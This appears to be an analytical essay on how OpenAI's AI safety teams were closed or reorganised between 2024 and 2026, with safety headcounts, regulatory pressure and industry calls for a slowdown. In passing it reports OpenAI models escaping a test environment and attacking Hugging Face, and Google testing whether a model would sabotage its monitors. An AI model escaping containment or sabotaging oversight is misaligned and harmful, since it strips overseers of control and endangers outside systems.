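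OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, in late 2024. Its staff studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, including the danger that a few companies would end up with too much power. OpenAI gave the staff a chance to find other jobs in the company, but Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, saw none that would let her do the work she wanted and left. As a witness for Elon Musk in May 2026, she told the jury it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

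The newspaper reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both AGI Readiness and Superalignment. That date cannot be right for Superalignment, because Kahn reported its closure in May 2024, The Information discussed it about two weeks later, and Goldman referred to it in August. Campbell may have mentioned the two closures together, or the reporter may have condensed what she said. Her account of AGI Readiness is more reliable because that was her own team.

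A third team, Mission Alignment, whose job was to keep OpenAI's systems safe and in line with human values, lasted until early 2026. OpenAI confirmed in February that it had reassigned the team's members and made their leader its "chief futurist" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

Preparedness lasted longest, but it soon lost its founder, Aleksander Mądry. OpenAI moved him to another research job in July 2024, nine months after announcing the team, according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. OpenAI delivered the policy on dangerous models it had promised, the Preparedness Framework. It had not promised the team any particular number of staff or share of its chips.

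In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems at OpenAI since 2024, left, and the company's safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research executive, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had closed Preparedness at the end of that month. OpenAI denied it, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The two sides largely agree on the facts, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Separate senior researchers now handle biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI calls this arrangement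 a team, but the Financial Times treated it as the team's closure.

The reorganisation came a few weeks after OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* pointed out that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public in an offering that might value it at $1 trillion. The company described the change as streamlining. Specialists may well test for biological weapons better if they work beside other biologists, but Constantin considers it a drawback that no single team now sees all the risks together.

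OpenAI's denial suggests that it still valued the team's name. That is consistent with ceremonial adoption, but equally with a company correcting a newspaper's mistake. Knowing how many people did the work before and after July, and whether any of them could delay a release, would distinguish the two.

The framework is more likely to last than the team. OpenAI adopted it voluntarily, but European law has required leading AI companies to have such a policy since August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In its version, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. Some safety experts told Fortune that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed the company's red lines.

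### Teams that lasted elsewhere

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Its interpretability research can be compared directly with OpenAI's, most of which stopped when Chris Olah left to help found Anthropic. Anthropic's interpretability team was still at work six years later. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team would concentrate on safety work likely to produce results within 18 months, because fully explaining how a model works had proved so difficult.

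Fortune (2025) reported that Leike also moved to Anthropic after resigning from OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI lost a team that year, but some of the team's expertise went to a competitor. Counting only the closures would therefore overestimate how much safety research the industry lost.

Shane Legg's technical safety team at Google DeepMind dates from the laboratory's early days, so it is older than OpenAI. Google was still doing this kind of work in October 2026, when it reported testing whether its Gemini 4 Argon model would sabotage the systems that monitor it. These two groups survived years of both low and high pressure, as one would expect at companies whose founders had worried about AI from the beginning.

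Safety could also be good business. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, with a prospectus that warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its market value was soon around $1 trillion, so its reputation for caution hasn't kept investors away.

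Some safety researchers no longer trust that reputation. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Former employees said it had at times struggled to keep its culture as it grew past 5,000 people. Their complaint is mainly that Anthropic is building dangerous systems at all, which would apply even if it had funded its safety teams well for years.

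### How many people work on safety

The most recent count comes from Olson's March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the column's figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

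Olson's total of 170 is a columnist's estimate, and Mentat points out that nobody has defined what counts as a safety job. Even if all 170 people worked for Anthropic, they would be only 3.4% of the 5,000 it employed by November. That seems low for a company with Anthropic's history, so the estimate may leave out many people Anthropic would include.

OpenAI's figure of 200 matches the one its director Zico Kolter gave in court, which included people who work on guardrails and investigate misuse. In August 2022, Jacob Hilton counted 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI, about a tenth of its staff. The number of people there working on some kind of safety has therefore probably risen a good deal since then, despite the closures, but their share of the staff has probably fallen. Two hundred people would be a tenth of a staff of 2,000, and OpenAI was almost certainly bigger than that by March 2026,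 so the share was below a tenth even on a much broader definition than Hilton's.

OpenAI has closed several teams devoted to longer-term dangers while employing more people to deal with the products it sells now, so counting teams gives a different impression from counting people. These changes are close to what Altman and Brockman described in 2024. They would also suit a company that mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity over its current products.

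### Whether the closures followed the pressure

If OpenAI created its teams only because of outside pressure, it should have been most inclined to close them when that pressure eased. It eased in the United States in January 2025, when President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's AI executive order on his first day in office. A few months later, Altman asked senators for regulation that would not slow OpenAI down.

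Pressure grew again in 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). That summer the Federal Trade Commission began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI and subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

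| Period | Outside pressure | What OpenAI's leaders said | What OpenAI did with its safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | High: Biden's order in force, a summit in Seoul | Joined new commitments on safety frameworks | Closed Superalignment |
| Late 2024 | Still fairly high | Had opposed a Californian safety bill, SB 1047 | Closed AGI Readiness |
| 2025 | Lower in the United States, rising in Europe | Asked for rules that would not slow OpenAI | Kept Preparedness and Mission Alignment |
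| February 2026 | Rising: SB 53 newly in force | No major new warning | Closed Mission Alignment; hired a new head of preparedness |
| July 2026 | Rising: a federal inquiry, European powers about to begin | Denied, in August, that Preparedness had closed | Put safety under research; divided Preparedness by subject |
| September to November 2026 | High | Supported a slowdown; proposed limits on AI | Dismissed three safety researchers |

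The timing of the closures does not fit the idea that safety teams close when outside pressure eases. OpenAI closed Superalignment days before governments met in Seoul to collect safety promises from AI companies, including OpenAI. It divided Preparedness just before European regulators gained their new powers. Both of OpenAI's remaining specialist teams survived the year in which American pressure was lowest.

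This fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI kept its teams to satisfy regulators, but defenders of the theory could make three replies. Governments had asked for testing and written policies, and OpenAI could provide both without Superalignment. Companies also take time to react, so weaker pressure in 2025 might have led OpenAI to close a team in 2026. And a team can survive while its work gets weaker. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, and OpenAI pointed to its updated framework in response. If that report is right, OpenAI may have reacted to the easing of pressure by testing its models less carefully rather than by closing teams.

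Each closure also has a more immediate explanation that doesn't involve government. Superalignment had lost both its leaders after a struggle over control of OpenAI. The company linked splitting up the Preparedness team to streamlining, when it was preparing to sell shares and its head of safety systems had just left.

### Warnings and staffing in 2026

The warnings returned in 2026, and this time much of the public attention came after them. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Olson had counted about a third as many safety staff at the four leading companies, so many of the signatories probably didn't work on safety. OpenAI reorganised its safety staff the same month.

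On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was resigning because AI might cause human extinction. His post spread widely, and attention to AI risk rose sharply in the following days, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). (Hendrycks organised the 2023 extinction statement and has an interest in such warnings being heard.) Amodei then called for a slowdown, and support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk drew still more attention. Much of the pressure in 2026 therefore came from warnings by an employee and then by the companies' leaders, whereas in 2023 politicians had been asking questions for weeks before the leaders signed a warning.

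The new statements also asked for more than the old one. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and letting the government block dangerous training runs. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei still opposed a general pause, but his plan went further than the state laws Anthropic had supported, which require companies to publish their safety practices. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency was "no longer sufficient" and that governments needed to do more.

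At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems could exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

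The companies would have to give something up if governments or competitors held them to these plans, so the plans are better evidence of belief than a signature on one sentence. But they are still proposals, and they have revived the suspicion of lobbying. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to launch their own body to set safety standards by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was a similar attempt at self-regulation.

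Safety staffing did not rise and fall with the warnings. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and supported the slowdown in 2026, but in between his company had a safety team of two or three people. Anthropic's leaders have been consistent in both their warnings and their safety staffing. OpenAI's leaders warned more strongly in autumn 2026 than they had for years, a few months after dividing the team that assessed catastrophic risks.

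That October OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that tests AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. The three worried that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made other employees afraid to disagree openly about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

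Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. If OpenAI's account is right, the case reveals little about how much the company values safety work, since any employer might dismiss people for mishandling confidential information. If Korbak's is right, OpenAI punished a safety researcher over his dealings with an outside evaluator. Its leaders' November proposal would probably need evaluators of that kind, because competitors would be unlikely to take a company's word that its safeguards were adequate.
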